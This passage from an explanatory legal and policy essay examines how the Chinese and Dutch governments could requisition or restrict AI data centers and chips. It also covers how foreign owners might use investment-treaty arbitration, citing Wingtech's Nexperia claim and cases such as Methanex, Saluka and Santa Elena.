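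This law would cover a data center without the arguments about "articles or materials" that an American president would face. The machines are goods, the building is a facility, and the law covers property that a company uses as well as property it owns. If a Chinese site had several owners, as the Denton site does, officials could therefore requisition everything together.

Chinese authorities must return requisitioned property after using it and compensate owners for damage and direct economic losses under separate state rules. Direct losses probably exclude the profit a developer would have made from its next model. China's constitution also requires compensation when the state takes private property. By law, an owner can challenge a requisition decision or the amount of compensation in court, but Chinese courts can't hear cases about acts of state, such as those involving national defense.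 The courts also answer to the Communist Party, so few companies would expect to win against the military during a mobilization.

In peacetime, the Chinese government has more often controlled which chips companies buy. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told private companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that officials had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Its unnamed sources said that sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

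The rule for state-funded sites resembles the conditions that Congress can attach to federal money. The instruction to private buyers goes further, and neither appears to have a published legal basis that a company could challenge. The Chinese government does have formal powers of this kind. In 2023 the regulator carried out a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and then told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. An informal instruction is quicker, and officials can quietly change it when domestic chips are scarce. A Chinese data center may therefore need both a license from Washington and at least tacit approval from Beijing to buy an advanced Nvidia chip.

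### Foreign owners and investment treaties

A foreign owner may have a claim that a domestic one lacks. More than 2,000 investment treaties let a company from one country take the government of another to international arbitration. Most of these treaties forbid expropriation without compensation and require fair and equitable treatment. The 2001 treaty between China and the Netherlands does both, and Wingtech would presumably rely on it.

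In May 2026 Wingtech was preparing an arbitration claim for more than $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. The claim was about six times the nearly 9 billion yuan Wingtech had written off on its stake in Nexperia. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted in the article, thought Wingtech was unlikely to win the full amount. He said that expropriation is hard to prove, and that the Enterprise Chamber acted so soon after the minister that the court's measures may have caused the losses instead.

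The second point is weaker than it sounds. Under international law, a country's courts are part of the state, so the Netherlands couldn't escape responsibility just by blaming its judges. But arbitrators rarely treat a court decision as a breach if the court followed a fair procedure, so Wingtech would have to show a serious failure in the Amsterdam case.

The government's main defense would be the police-powers doctrine, under which a state owes no compensation for losses from a genuine, nondiscriminatory rule that serves a public purpose. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient of a gasoline additive, sought almost $1 billion after California banned the additive, which was contaminating groundwater. The tribunal rejected the claim and said that such a rule isn't normally an expropriation unless the government has promised the investor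 not to regulate.

*Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006) is closer to the Nexperia case. Saluka, a Dutch company, held a large stake in a failing Czech bank. The central bank put an administrator in charge, who sold the business to a competitor within days. The tribunal held that this was lawful regulation, not expropriation, although Saluka's shares had become worthless. Saluka still won its claim of unfair treatment because the government had helped other troubled banks but not this one. Under that precedent, Wingtech would do better to argue that the Netherlands had treated it worse for being Chinese than to argue that it had lost its property. The Dutch government would answer that it had acted on evidence about how Nexperia was being run.

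The police-powers doctrine gives a government much less protection when it takes property outright. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica had expropriated a stretch of coast to protect its wildlife, and the tribunal held that the environmental purpose didn't reduce the compensation due. A government would therefore have a decent defense against a foreign owner if it halted large training runs under a general safety law, but a poor one if it requisitioned the owner's accelerators for its own research.

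Some treaties also have an exception for essential security. India canceled a contract that gave a company capacity on two satellites, partly because its armed forces wanted the radio spectrum. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), the tribunal's majority held that the exception covered the 60% of the spectrum reserved for military use, and that India had to pay for the rest. Under a treaty with a similar clause, a government that seized a whole cluster but needed only part of it for defense might have to pay for the remainder.

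Many large owners of compute can't bring such a claim. The United States has no treaty with Britain, the Netherlands or China that lets investors go to arbitration. If one of those governments took a Microsoft data center, Microsoft would have to rely on local courts unless it held the site through a company in a country with a suitable treaty. Within the EU, using a company in another member state may not work, because the Court of Justice held in *Achmea* (2018) that an investor from one member state can't use such a treaty to take another to arbitration. Chinese owners in Britain are covered by a 1986 treaty between the two countries, but it allows arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation, which may be of little use if the British government denies expropriating anything.
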